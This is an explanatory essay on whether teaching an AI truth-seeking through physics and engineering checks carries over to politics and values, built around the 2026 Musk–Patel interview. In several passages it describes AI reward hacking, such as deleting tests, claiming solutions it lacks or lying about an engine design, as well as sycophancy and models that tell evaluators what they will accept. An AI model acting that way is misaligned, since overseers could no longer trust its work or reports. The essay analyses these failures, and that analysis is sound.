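# Truth-seeking as a training target for AI: does skill in physics carry over to values and politics?

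## The argument and the terms it uses

Truth-seeking is a disposition to look for what is true and to revise one's views on evidence, regardless of what answer anyone wants. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, has made it the declared aim of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and thinks it matters for safety as well as quality. He argues that an AI can learn truth-seeking from engineering. Designs that rest on false beliefs fail, so a system that learns from tests of its designs has to get things right, and it should bring that habit to other subjects. That last step is doubtful, because most questions about values and politics can't be tested in this way.

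### The exchange with Patel

Musk made the case on 5 February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX aims to put people on Mars so that civilisation survives a disaster on Earth, and Patel asked why a dangerous AI would not travel there on the same ship. Musk answered that xAI's mission is to understand the universe and that nobody can do that while deluded. Patel then asked how he would keep Grok rigorously truth-seeking as it got smarter.

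Part of Musk's answer was a method of reasoning he called "critical thinking 101": choose axioms as close to true as possible, make sure they do not contradict one another, and draw only the conclusions that follow, with the right probability. The rest was about physics. "There's no bullshitting physics," he told Patel, because a rocket with a design error blows up. He concluded that an AI that discovers new physics, or invents technology that works, must be extremely truth-seeking.

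Patel replied that plenty of Soviet physicists discovered new physics, and so did physicists in Nazi Germany. He said a person can be "really truth-seeking in that one particular way", and we would still not want communist scientists to become more and more powerful. A future Grok might likewise be superb at physics without being any safer.

Musk did not dispute that those physicists were good or that they had to be truth-seeking to make things work, but he disputed what we can infer about their beliefs from their careers: "If you're stuck in some system, it doesn't mean you believe in that system." His example was Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer. Patel replied that von Braun still helped the regime, and added the physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom he called an enthusiastic Nazi. Both men's histories are more complicated than either speaker suggested. Musk ended the exchange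 on this point by saying that people who cannot escape a system will do their physics inside it.

When Patel pressed Musk on why skill in science would make Grok care about human consciousness, he replied, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties," and said that trying was better than not trying. He also argued that a curious AI would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This is a separate claim about values, and it has little to do with his point about exploding rockets.

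A few minutes later Patel raised the problem again, this time in terms of training. He said that most of the computing power in training goes into teaching models to solve problems, and very little of that touches politics. A model can cheat on those problems by claiming a solution it does not have, or by deleting the test that would have exposed the failure. Today people catch such tricks, but an AI that designs SpaceX's next engine in a way no human can follow might earn its reward by lying about the design. Musk answered, "Reality is the best verifier." Patel objected that a model can be perfectly correct about the laws of physics and still lie to us. Musk said that it must at least know what is physically real, that this was "a very big deal", and that physics is the one thing you can't fool. Patel agreed that you can't fool physics, but said "you can fool our ability to tell what it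 did with reality." Musk replied only that humans fool other humans all the time.

### Where xAI's aim came from

Musk had held the idea for almost three years by then, since before xAI had a product. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe" (Fortune, 2023). He complained that ChatGPT had a liberal bias. *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023) quoted his warning in the same interview that training AI to be deceptive is a path to dystopia. So the project involved both a political grievance and a theory of safety from the beginning.

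xAI went public that July. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, reported its plan to build an artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn the tasks that humans can, "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe". Some listeners found this vague. Musk did not, because, as Fox Business' *Musk tells Twitter users xAI will aim to solve mysteries* quoted him, "understanding the universe is the entire purpose of physics". Several of the founding staff had come from physics or mathematics, one of them by way of the Large Hadron Collider.

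In the launch talk, transcribed on Readwise, Musk calls a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI the safest kind to build. One reason he gives is that if you program a particular morality into a system, someone can flip it and get the opposite, which he calls the inverse morality problem. Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"* described the plan in similar terms, as safety through curiosity instead of programmed morality. The plan therefore relies on truth-seeking to produce good conduct. A developer who trained values directly would lose less if truth-seeking in physics did not carry over to other subjects.

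Musk's practice may have changed since the interview. SpaceX had absorbed xAI three days earlier, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In August, Musk told SpaceX staff that Grok would learn from the company's internal data and inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs, and he asked them to think of themselves as its parents. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that the aim is to instil human-aligned values. Grok would then learn values from engineers' opinions rather than from how engines behave. This is one speech, and the company has not specified which data it will use, but it suggests that Musk no longer expects physics alone to instil those values.

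### How a model learns from a check

A language model such as Grok first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The verifier is whatever decides if an answer earns reward, and it can be a program, a person or an experiment. When the verifier is an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer or running tests on code, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

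A little notation shows what this kind of training can and cannot see. Call the task x and the model's answer y. The model gives answer y with probability π(y | x), and the verifier returns V(x, y), which is 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. Training tries to raise the model's average reward,

J = Σ π(y | x) · V(x, y), summed over all possible answers y.

J has no term for what the model believes or why it gave its answer. If one model understands the problem and another exploits a gap in the check, and both pass nine times in ten, they get the same score. Which of the two training produces depends on which is easier to reach from the starting model and on how good the check is.

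Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, as in Patel's example of the deleted test. The coder wanted a working program, but the verifier measured whether any test failed, and there were no tests left to fail.

Musk's remark about reality amounts to saying that some verifiers have no such gaps. This is partly right. An external check is a test whose result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the claim, so persuasion affects it much less than it affects a human judge, and a rocket launch is about as external as a check can be. But somebody still has to choose the test, read the instruments and decide which claim the result bears on. A test stand can measure the thrust of Patel's engine, and eloquence won't change the reading. The same firing provides very little evidence about the engine's hundredth flight, and none about whether the AI gave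 its real reasons for the design or mentioned the flaw it noticed. Each of those would need its own check, and for some there may be none that people can carry out. An unverifiable claim is one with no available external check, for now or in principle. Many claims about what an AI intends are unverifiable today, as is a good part of ethics and politics.

An evaluation simulator is a model that gives the answer its evaluator would accept instead of the one it believes. Where the check is perfect, it behaves exactly like an honest model, because the acceptable answer and the true answer are the same. The two models differ only where the evaluator can be wrong, so a long record of correct physics is not enough to distinguish them. Sycophancy, or changing an answer to agree with the user, is similar, with the user in the evaluator's place.

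When asked how xAI would deal with reward hacking, Musk turned from physics to tools for inspecting models. He told Patel that he wants "very good ways to look inside the mind of the AI", including debuggers that trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin, and he praised the rival company Anthropic for its work on this. One simple tool of this kind is a probe, a classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. It seems sensible to want such tools, but in doing so Musk concedes much of Patel's point, because nobody would need to inspect an AI for deception if reality exposed every lie.

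### Truth-seeking, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Musk uses "truth-seeking" for several things. At the 2023 launch, in the Readwise transcript, he used it to mean shrinking "the error between what you think is true and what is actually true", which concerns the accuracy of beliefs. Three years later he told Patel that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", which concerns the accuracy of speech. In the same conversation he warned against making an AI say things it does not believe, which concerns lying. He cited HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after being ordered to take them to the monolith without letting them know about it. Patel did not dispute this warning, and it is the least controversial part of Musk's position. But a developer can avoid training a model to lie without training it on physics, so agreement about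 lying does little to support the larger argument.

Truthfulness is saying what is true, while honesty is saying what one believes to be true. A weather forecaster who studies the charts carefully, concludes that tomorrow will be dry and says so has been honest but not truthful if it rains. She may well have been truth-seeking too, since careful inquiry can still lead to a wrong answer.

A toxicologist might correctly work out that her employer's product is harmful and keep quiet. She did everything right as an inquirer. If she publicly denies the finding, she is neither truthful nor honest. If she talks only about other things, everything she says may be true and sincere, which makes her both truthful and honest on the narrow definitions. Those definitions cover only what a speaker says, so she can still mislead people by leaving things out. This is a serious gap for an AI that advises people,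 and closing it requires a further commitment to volunteer what matters.

Calibration is a match between stated confidence and how often one is right: of the claims that a calibrated speaker makes with 70% confidence, about 70% are true. It sounds like a good stand-in for truth-seeking, and it is measurable, but one can have it without inquiring into anything. Suppose that it rains on 30 days in every 100. One forecaster never looks out of the window and announces a 30% chance of rain each morning. Another studies the charts, gives a 90% chance on 25 of the days and 10% on the other 75, and those figures hold up, which makes 22.5 + 7.5 = 30 rainy days. Both are perfectly calibrated. What the second has and the first lacks is resolution, the ability to tell the likelier days from the less likely. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for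 none), picks up both qualities, with lower scores better:

- the forecaster who never looks: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- the forecaster who studies the charts: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, on both kinds of day

Training can also improve a model's resolution while making its calibration worse. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a forum post from a research fellowship at Anthropic, reports this result for models trained to forecast events by imitating example answers. Reinforcement learning with the Brier score as reward improved both qualities, and it improved resolution by more than imitation did.

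The same post illustrates how honesty differs from truth-seeking by imagining a chatbot in 1543, trained heavily on church texts. A user asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. In one version, the chatbot thinks he probably is, but it notices that the user is a clergyman who will be angry and answers that the theory is false. In another, it concludes that the theory is false because it contradicts the Pope, and says so. The two answers are identical, but only the first is a lie, and no amount of training in honesty would correct the second chatbot's error. The chatbot seeks the truth only in a third version, where it decides that astronomical observations are a better source than the Pope and then waits to see how well the theory predicts new ones.

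*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs that its training left in it. The definition at the start uses the word "disposition" because the argument from physics requires a little more than an ability. A model might be able to question its beliefs when a researcher asks it to, but never do so otherwise. Such a model would be of little use on a political question where its training had already supplied a comfortable answer.

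The post sees a further difficulty in its own definition, which is to say when a model ought to challenge its beliefs. "When this brings them closer to the truth" would be the natural answer, but outside subjects like mathematics that is hard to turn into a measurement, and the post thinks that mathematics is hardly where truth-seeking matters most. (*Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, the summary of the series it belongs to, puts the contrast starkly: models can do maths and code but not good philosophy.) So it comes at the matter from the other side, with seven ways of failing to seek truth:

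- hiding conceptual confusion under technical detail
- tailoring answers so as to offend nobody
- repeating common wisdom where the problem calls for a new idea
- confirmation bias, where reasoning drifts towards what the model already believed
- sycophancy that creeps into the reasoning itself, so that the model stops considering what the user would not like
- holding beliefs that do not fit together
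- writing so vaguely that nothing could prove the answer wrong

Some of these can be measured without knowing the right answer, so they can be tested even on unverifiable claims. Confirmation bias is the clearest example. Let p be a reasoner's confidence in a claim before thinking it over, and p′ its confidence afterwards. If the reasoner is rational, the average of p′ over many cases that began at p should equal p, because a reasoner who could predict which way its confidence would move should already have moved it. If the change in a model's confidence is predictable from p and is always toward its first opinion, its reasoning is faulty, whether or not the claim is true.

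No single fix seems to work for all these failures. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that training on one measure was useless or harmful on another about half the time. Instructions that made models better at forecasting did not tend to make them better at judging academic papers; across the instructions tested, the correlation was zero. The post concludes that truth-seeking is probably a cluster of separate traits with one name. It describes itself as stage-setting, not conclusive, and its results call for some caution because several of the failures were scored by another AI, whose ratings correlated with human ones at about 0.6. Still, this first attempt to measure truth-seeking did not find the single trait that Musk's argument assumes a model can learn in one area and use in another.

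### Five premises

Musk did not set his argument out in steps. To get from exploding rockets to an AI that we could trust on, say, immigration or the rights of animals, it needs at least these:

1. Reality punishes error in physics and engineering.
2. Training against that punishment instils a disposition to seek truth, and not only skill at passing the check.
3. The disposition carries over to questions that nobody can check.
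4. On values and politics there is something true, or at least better supported, to find.
5. A system that finds it will say so and act on it.

"Carry-over" in premise 3 means the effect of training in one domain on behaviour in another. Researchers call it transfer or generalization.

Patel accepts premise 1. His remarks about reward hacking are an objection to premise 2, because a model that deletes the tests has learned only to pass the check. His examples of the Soviet and German physicists bear on premise 3 (carry-over) and premise 5 (saying so and acting on it), and for the sake of those examples he grants that the physicists were truth-seeking in their own field. His point that a model can be right about physics and still lie to us also bears on premise 5. Neither he nor Musk discussed premise 4, although without it a truth-seeking AI would have nothing to find on the questions where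 people most want to know whose side it will take.

Musk's reply about being stuck in a system defends premise 3 only by weakening premise 5. If a physicist under Hitler saw the regime for what it was, his clear thinking may have carried over from physics to politics, but the regime still got its rockets. If he believed in the regime, his clear thinking did not carry over. Zvi Mowshowitz drew the practical conclusion in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that such governments were largely content for physicists to care about getting rockets to fly, as long as the people in charge chose the targets.

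Musk could fairly say that these are bad test cases because the physicists were coerced, and what a man does under threat of death tells us little about what he would do if he were free. Grok faces no such threat, but it is hardly free either. Its owner chooses what it learns from and can retrain it if he dislikes its answers, and a government that got hold of the model could do the same. If the physicists' defence is that they had no choice, it is not obvious why an AI in that position would do better.

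Musk claims only that truth-seeking in physics improves the odds of good judgement elsewhere, so Patel's counterexamples don't refute him, as they would if he had claimed a guarantee. Testing his claim requires knowing how much each step improves the odds, and an argument with several fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to hold as a whole. If premise 1 is true and each of the other four has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These figures are only an illustration, and an AI might turn out well for reasons unrelated to this argument.

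Musk's fallback, that trying is better than not trying, is easier to defend, but its strength depends on what the trying replaces. If training against reality is added to other work on an AI's values, it could hardly do much harm by Musk's standards and might do good. But in 2023 he offered the search for truth as a substitute for programming in a morality, so it has to work better than programming in a morality would.

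## Which claims reality can check

Patel accepted Musk's first premise, that reality punishes error in physics and engineering, and for rocket engines it is plainly true. It holds less well in some other parts of physics, and it holds for more of politics than one might expect. How much anyone can learn from a test depends on at least five properties:

- speed: how soon the result arrives
- cost: what each attempt uses up in money, equipment or risk to people
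- attribution: whether a failure shows which belief was wrong
- independence: how little the result depends on the opinion of whoever judges it
- coverage: how much of what we want to know the result settles

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei wants checks that are fast, can run on many answers at once, track quality closely, and rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. He also wants "objective truth", meaning that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Agreement is a weaker condition than independence. Most educated Europeans in 1543 agreed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and Soviet biologists had to agree with Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose rejection of genetics Stalin backed. Wei leaves out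 attribution and coverage, which matter more for deciding what an AI's success proves than for predicting what AI will master.

Rough grades for six kinds of claim look like this:

| Claim | Speed | Cost | Attribution | Independence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This engine gives enough thrust (test firing) | minutes, once someone has built it | high | fair, with good instruments | high | this engine, in these conditions |
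| This theorem follows (computer-checked proof) | seconds to hours | usually low | excellent: the checker stops at the faulty step | very high | the exact statement in the code |
| This drug saves lives (randomised trial) | years | very high | good for the average patient, poor for any one | high, if nobody knows who got the drug | patients like those in the trial |
| The early universe briefly expanded at enormous speed (telescopes) | decades | very high | poor: rival theories fit the same data | fairly high | a few surviving traces |
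| This tax cut raised growth (economic data) | years | high, and the public bears it | poor: too much else changes | moderate: analysts choose the comparison | one country in one period |
| Eating animals is wrong (no agreed test) | – | – | – | low | only the factual claims behind it |

Even in Musk's own example, investigators can agree that a rocket failed and still disagree about which decision was the mistake. In June 2015 a SpaceX Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station broke apart a little over two minutes after launch. SpaceX concluded that a strut inside an oxygen tank had snapped far below its rated load, probably because of a flaw in the metal. NASA's independent reviewers thought the strut could have failed for other reasons too, and they said SpaceX had made a design error by using an industrial-grade part there.

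A check with poor coverage can mislead people even when it is accurate. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Monitors accurately showed that the irregular beats went away, but they didn't show whether the drugs improved survival, which was what the doctors wanted to know. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then assigned patients at random to a placebo or to one of two such drugs. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

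### Degrees of checking in mathematics

Mathematics has better checks than any other subject, but even those vary a good deal. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

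About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The three withdrawn papers had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Such a check would catch a sign error. OpenAI promises more Lean proofs as it obtains them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so some of the remaining papers should move from the weaker kind of checking to the stronger.

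Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to check that it is the right statement. Xena, a blog about putting mathematics into Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. This version is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

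A proof can also be correct but establish less than the paper's main result. According to Xena, around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code covers only a corollary, which is an impressive achievement in itself, according to the blog.

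For a short theorem, an expert can compare the code with the paper in minutes. But stating the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math proved in Lean in October 2026, took about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blog's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a garbled version of the theorem would be false and so have no proof. Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the blog's author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to compile it. None of this is a reason to doubt the results, and the blog's author expects OpenAI's proofs to pass the tests that people have not yet done. But even the strictest check there is still depends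 on human judgement about what to prove.

### Where physics outruns its tests

Musk told Patel that when an AI discovers new physics, we should ask whether anyone can devise an experiment to verify it. Nobody can do this at present for some of the best-known ideas in physics. String theory is an attempt to unite gravity with the other forces, and physicists generally expect its distinctive effects to appear at around a million billion times the energy of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe and can't rerun its beginning. In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced what looked like direct traces of a burst of expansion in the early universe. Within a year, a joint analysis with the Planck satellite team showed that dust in our galaxy could account for much of the signal.

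Rival interpretations of quantum mechanics are harder still to test. On the many-worlds view, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. On the pilot-wave view, only one happens, because particles have definite positions throughout and a wave guides them. Both views predict the same results for every experiment physicists can now run, so physicists choose between them by judging simplicity and plausibility, much as philosophers do with their own theories.

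Musk could reply that this hardly matters for his plan. He told Patel that there are not many fundamental laws and that, once we understand them, engineering's share of the work "rounds up to 100%". Engineering has good checks, but an AI that learned mainly from it would have had little practice with speculative physics, let alone politics.

### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists have similarly studied when experience improves people's judgement and when it only makes them surer of themselves. Robin Hogarth described an early twentieth-century New York physician with a reputation for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted the disease, and his predictions always came true because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands. Hogarth called this a wicked learning environment, one where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In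 a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the judgement that led to it.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the idea more exact by separating the setting where someone learns, L, from the setting where they apply the lesson, T. The environment is kind when the information in L and T matches, apart from random noise, and wicked when it differs systematically. The running example is a personnel manager who hires only people who score above 10 on a test, and so never finds out how the others would have done. Here L is only a part of T. In another version, L and T overlap but the manager has distorted L, because the people he hired got excellent mentors and would have done well whatever the test measured. In the worst case, L and T have nothing in common, as when the manager judges candidates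 by their looks. Seeing more cases may not help with any of these problems, since the extra cases have the same gap.

On this account the same experience can be kind for one purpose and wicked for another, as years of test firings are kind for designing the next engine and wicked for judging an immigration policy. If L is the set of problems with an automatic check and T is everything people will ask an AI, L excludes the unverifiable questions in T by definition, and adding more checked problems won't bring them in. In Musk's favour, Hogarth and colleagues deal only with the information in the two settings, and a learner might still carry over a useful habit, such as looking for evidence against its own view.

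In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when we should trust an expert's intuition. Klein had spent his career studying the skill of people like fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent his studying the mistakes that intuition leads to. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They set two conditions. The environment must contain regularities that reveal what is going on, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. Stock pickers fail the first, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict its future.

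Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experience had produced real expertise. The successes included physicists, mathematicians, astronomers and test pilots, and the failures included stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, and Kahneman and Klein think such "fractionated expertise" is the rule. An auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. People don't feel this difference in skill, because their confidence depends largely on how consistent their information is and often has little to do with its quality.

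The parallel is imperfect, because the paper is about quick intuitive judgements and Musk wants an AI to reason step by step from sound premises. But if skill at one part of an auditor's job can fail to carry over to another, we should want direct evidence before assuming that skill with rockets carries over to politics.

### Scoring political forecasts

Political forecasts can be checked against events, even though intelligence analysts did badly in Shanteau's review. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He typically gave them three possible outcomes, such as more of something, less of it or no change, and asked for the probability of each. He collected more than 80,000 probabilities this way and compared them with what happened. In *Expert Political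 Judgment* (2005) he reported that the average expert did about as well as someone who gave each outcome one chance in three, and that simple statistical rules did better.

Kahneman and Klein blame the task, because large historical developments are too complex to foresee years ahead. They ask us to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody could say how. Even when a claim can be checked well against reality, a learner can get very little from the check. A forecast about 2050 is easy to score in 2050, but that feedback is too late and too sparse to train anyone.

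Over shorter periods people can do much better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament with around 500 questions about world events, most of which had an answer within a year. Thousands of volunteers took part through Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About 70% of its best forecasters kept that rank from one year to the next, far more than luck would explain. A human crowd also showed skill on the event questions in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, with a Brier score of 0.15. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

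These results depended on careful preparation. Wei observes that people can often make a task easier to check by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key. Tournament organisers do something similar when they word a question so that nobody can dispute the outcome. But not every question can be worded this way. "Will inflation be above 5% in December?" makes a good tournament question, but voters care more about "Is the government managing the economy well?", which does not.

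Tetlock's earlier study also found that experts who applied one big idea to every case forecast worse than those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds. Musk's method of choosing true axioms and deducing what follows works well in mathematics. In politics, it could easily lead an AI to force every case to fit its axioms, unless it was willing to revise them.

### One political claim in parts

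Most political claims combine parts that can be checked against reality with parts that can't. Anyone who argues that the minimum wage should be raised, for example, relies on several kinds of claim.

Some claims are about things we can measure, such as how many workers earn the minimum wage and how many of those workers live in poor households. We can check these fairly quickly using payroll records and household surveys, and the answers don't depend much on the politics of whoever looks them up.

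Others are causal, and the main one is whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger tested this when New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after the rise. Average staffing, counted in full-time jobs, went from 20.4 to 21.0 in New Jersey and from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

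(21.0 − 20.4) − (21.2 − 23.3) = 0.6 + 2.1 = 2.7 jobs per restaurant

That is a gain, where many economists had expected a loss. The calculation assumes that without the rise New Jersey would have changed as Pennsylvania did, which nobody can observe. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records from restaurants in the same two states and found that jobs fell. Card and Krueger then used official employment data and found little effect either way. All of them were testing a claim against reality, and they still disagreed because this check is weak at attributing a change to its cause.

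The claim also rests on forecasts. In 2021 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Congress did not pass the bill, and a forecast of a policy's effects can be checked only if the policy is tried, so nobody will find out how accurate the estimate was.

Some claims depend on definitions, which are partly a matter of choice. No experiment can settle whether a worker whose hours fall by half has "lost a job", or where poverty begins. But it is easy to check whether a speaker keeps to one definition or switches when it suits the argument.

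Finally, even if everyone accepted the Budget Office's figures, somebody would still have to decide whether lifting 900,000 people out of poverty is worth losing 1.4 million jobs, and whether it is fair that some workers lose so that others gain. Philosophers disagree about whether such a judgement can be true at all. Evidence can still show that a judgement rests on a factual mistake, or that a person weighs jobs heavily in this debate and ignores them in the next. So Musk's argument applies to more of politics than Patel's examples suggest. An AI that got the measurements right and was frank about the disputed causal evidence would improve most arguments about the minimum wage, even if it couldn't help with the value judgement.

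### Unchecked for now, or for good

People are not very good at predicting which claims will remain impossible to check. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn what the stars are made of. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from the dark lines in its light. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. An AI's real intentions may also become checkable if the tools for looking inside models improve enough.

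Other claims look permanently impossible to check. Nobody can rerun 2021 with the $15 minimum wage, although there is presumably a fact about what would have happened. Whether a reduction in poverty is worth the lost jobs is a different kind of question, because it is hard to describe any observation that would settle it, even with perfect instruments and unlimited time.

Training does not currently reward a model for getting any of these claims right. But if a claim may become checkable later, people can record the model's answer now and score it then, so a convenient falsehood might be exposed. If a claim can never be checked, the model doesn't face that risk and will be honest only if it has some other reason to be.

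## Physicists and engineers under Hitler and Stalin

Scientists who worked for Hitler and Stalin constantly tested their technical ideas against reality, but on politics they had strong reasons to say whatever the authorities wanted. Their lives therefore test premises 3 (carry-over) and 5 (saying so and acting on it). Patel and Musk both cited such scientists in the interview, and each got part of one scientist's biography wrong.

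### Von Braun and the V-2

Musk said the Nazis put Wernher von Braun on death row for saying that he didn't want to make weapons and only wanted to go to the Moon, and took him off it at the last minute because he was their best rocket engineer. This is partly true. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested von Braun, his brother and two colleagues, apparently over drunken remarks at a party that Germany would probably lose the war and that their main task was to build a spaceship. He was held for ten days, according to his biographer Michael Neufeld in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis* (2019), until his army superior, Walter Dornberger, and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, got him out by vouching that the V-2 missile programme could not do without him. Neufeld calls the arrest dangerous but describes no trial or death sentence.

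Musk's larger point, that von Braun was stuck in a system he didn't believe in, is wrong for most of the Nazi period. Von Braun was a Prussian baron who had dreamed since his teens of leading an expedition to the Moon, and he began working for the German army shortly before Hitler took power. He joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and became an officer in the SS, Heinrich Himmler's political army, in 1940. He was under pressure both times, though Neufeld thinks he could probably have made an excuse to stay out of the SS. He had 400 people working for him at 25 and 5,000 at 30. Neufeld told Diane Tedeschi, in *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know*, that von Braun was "quite comfortable with the Nazis" until late in the war, and that even after his arrest he worked day and night on the missile.

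By then concentration camp prisoners were building the V-2. University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers* describes the engineers' part in the decision to use them. In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, who ran V-2 production, recommended using camp labour. That August, after British bombers hit the rocket centre at Peenemünde, von Braun chaired a staff meeting that recommended using prisoners to build the missiles underground. The SS housed them in the tunnels of an old mine, where blasting went on day and night, and 3,000 had died by the end of the first winter. Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths at this site to the V-2, about twice as many as the missile's strikes caused. Von Braun visited the underground plant at least a dozen times.

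Von Braun's motives are hard to read even in his own letters. On 15 August 1944 he wrote to a manager at the plant about a workshop for skilled prisoners. He had gone to Buchenwald to find suitable men and had arranged their transfer with the commandant. In the same letter he suggested giving a captive French physicist, Charles Sadron, privileges such as civilian clothes to make him more willing to work independently. His colleague Ernst Stuhlinger defended him in Stuhlinger and Neufeld (2003), *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor*, an exchange between the two men. Stuhlinger recalled that the camp had horrified von Braun and that he hoped to get Sadron and a few others away from it. Sadron, who turned the offer down, later called von Braun's attitude "almost generous". Neufeld replied that someone with good intentions can still share responsibility for the crimes of the organisation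 he works for.

The V-2 was an engineering breakthrough that rocket builders in several countries later started from, but it failed as a weapon. In the National WWII Museum interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld calls it "an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb on an enemy city" and says Germany would have done better to invest in aircraft. Test flights showed von Braun whether his rocket flew, but not whether it was worth building, let alone whether it was right to build it with slave labour.

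### Heisenberg's compromises

Patel was wrong to call Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, an enthusiastic Nazi. Heisenberg never joined the party, and his biographer David Cassidy, writing in Physics Today in 2000, describes him as "neither a Nazi nor a Nazi supporter". In July 1937 an SS newspaper called him a "white Jew" for teaching modern theoretical physics and implied that he belonged in a concentration camp. Himmler cleared him after a year-long investigation. But he advised Heisenberg to keep the results of research apart from the politics of the people who had produced them, which in effect meant that he could go on using relativity as long as he didn't speak up for Einstein.

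Patel was more accurate about whom Heisenberg helped. Heisenberg was a nationalist who wanted Germany to win the war, and he belonged to a circle that believed, naively in Cassidy's view, that it could get rid of Hitler afterwards. He sought and accepted the job of scientific director of the army's nuclear fission research. The historian Mark Walker established that he also travelled through occupied Europe as a representative of Germany's office for cultural propaganda. In October 1943, just after many Dutch Jews had been deported to Auschwitz, he reportedly told colleagues in the Netherlands that democracy lacked the energy to rule Europe, that the choice was therefore between Germany and Russia, and that German leadership would be "the lesser evil". The remark comes from a Dutch colleague's later account, so the wording may not be exact.

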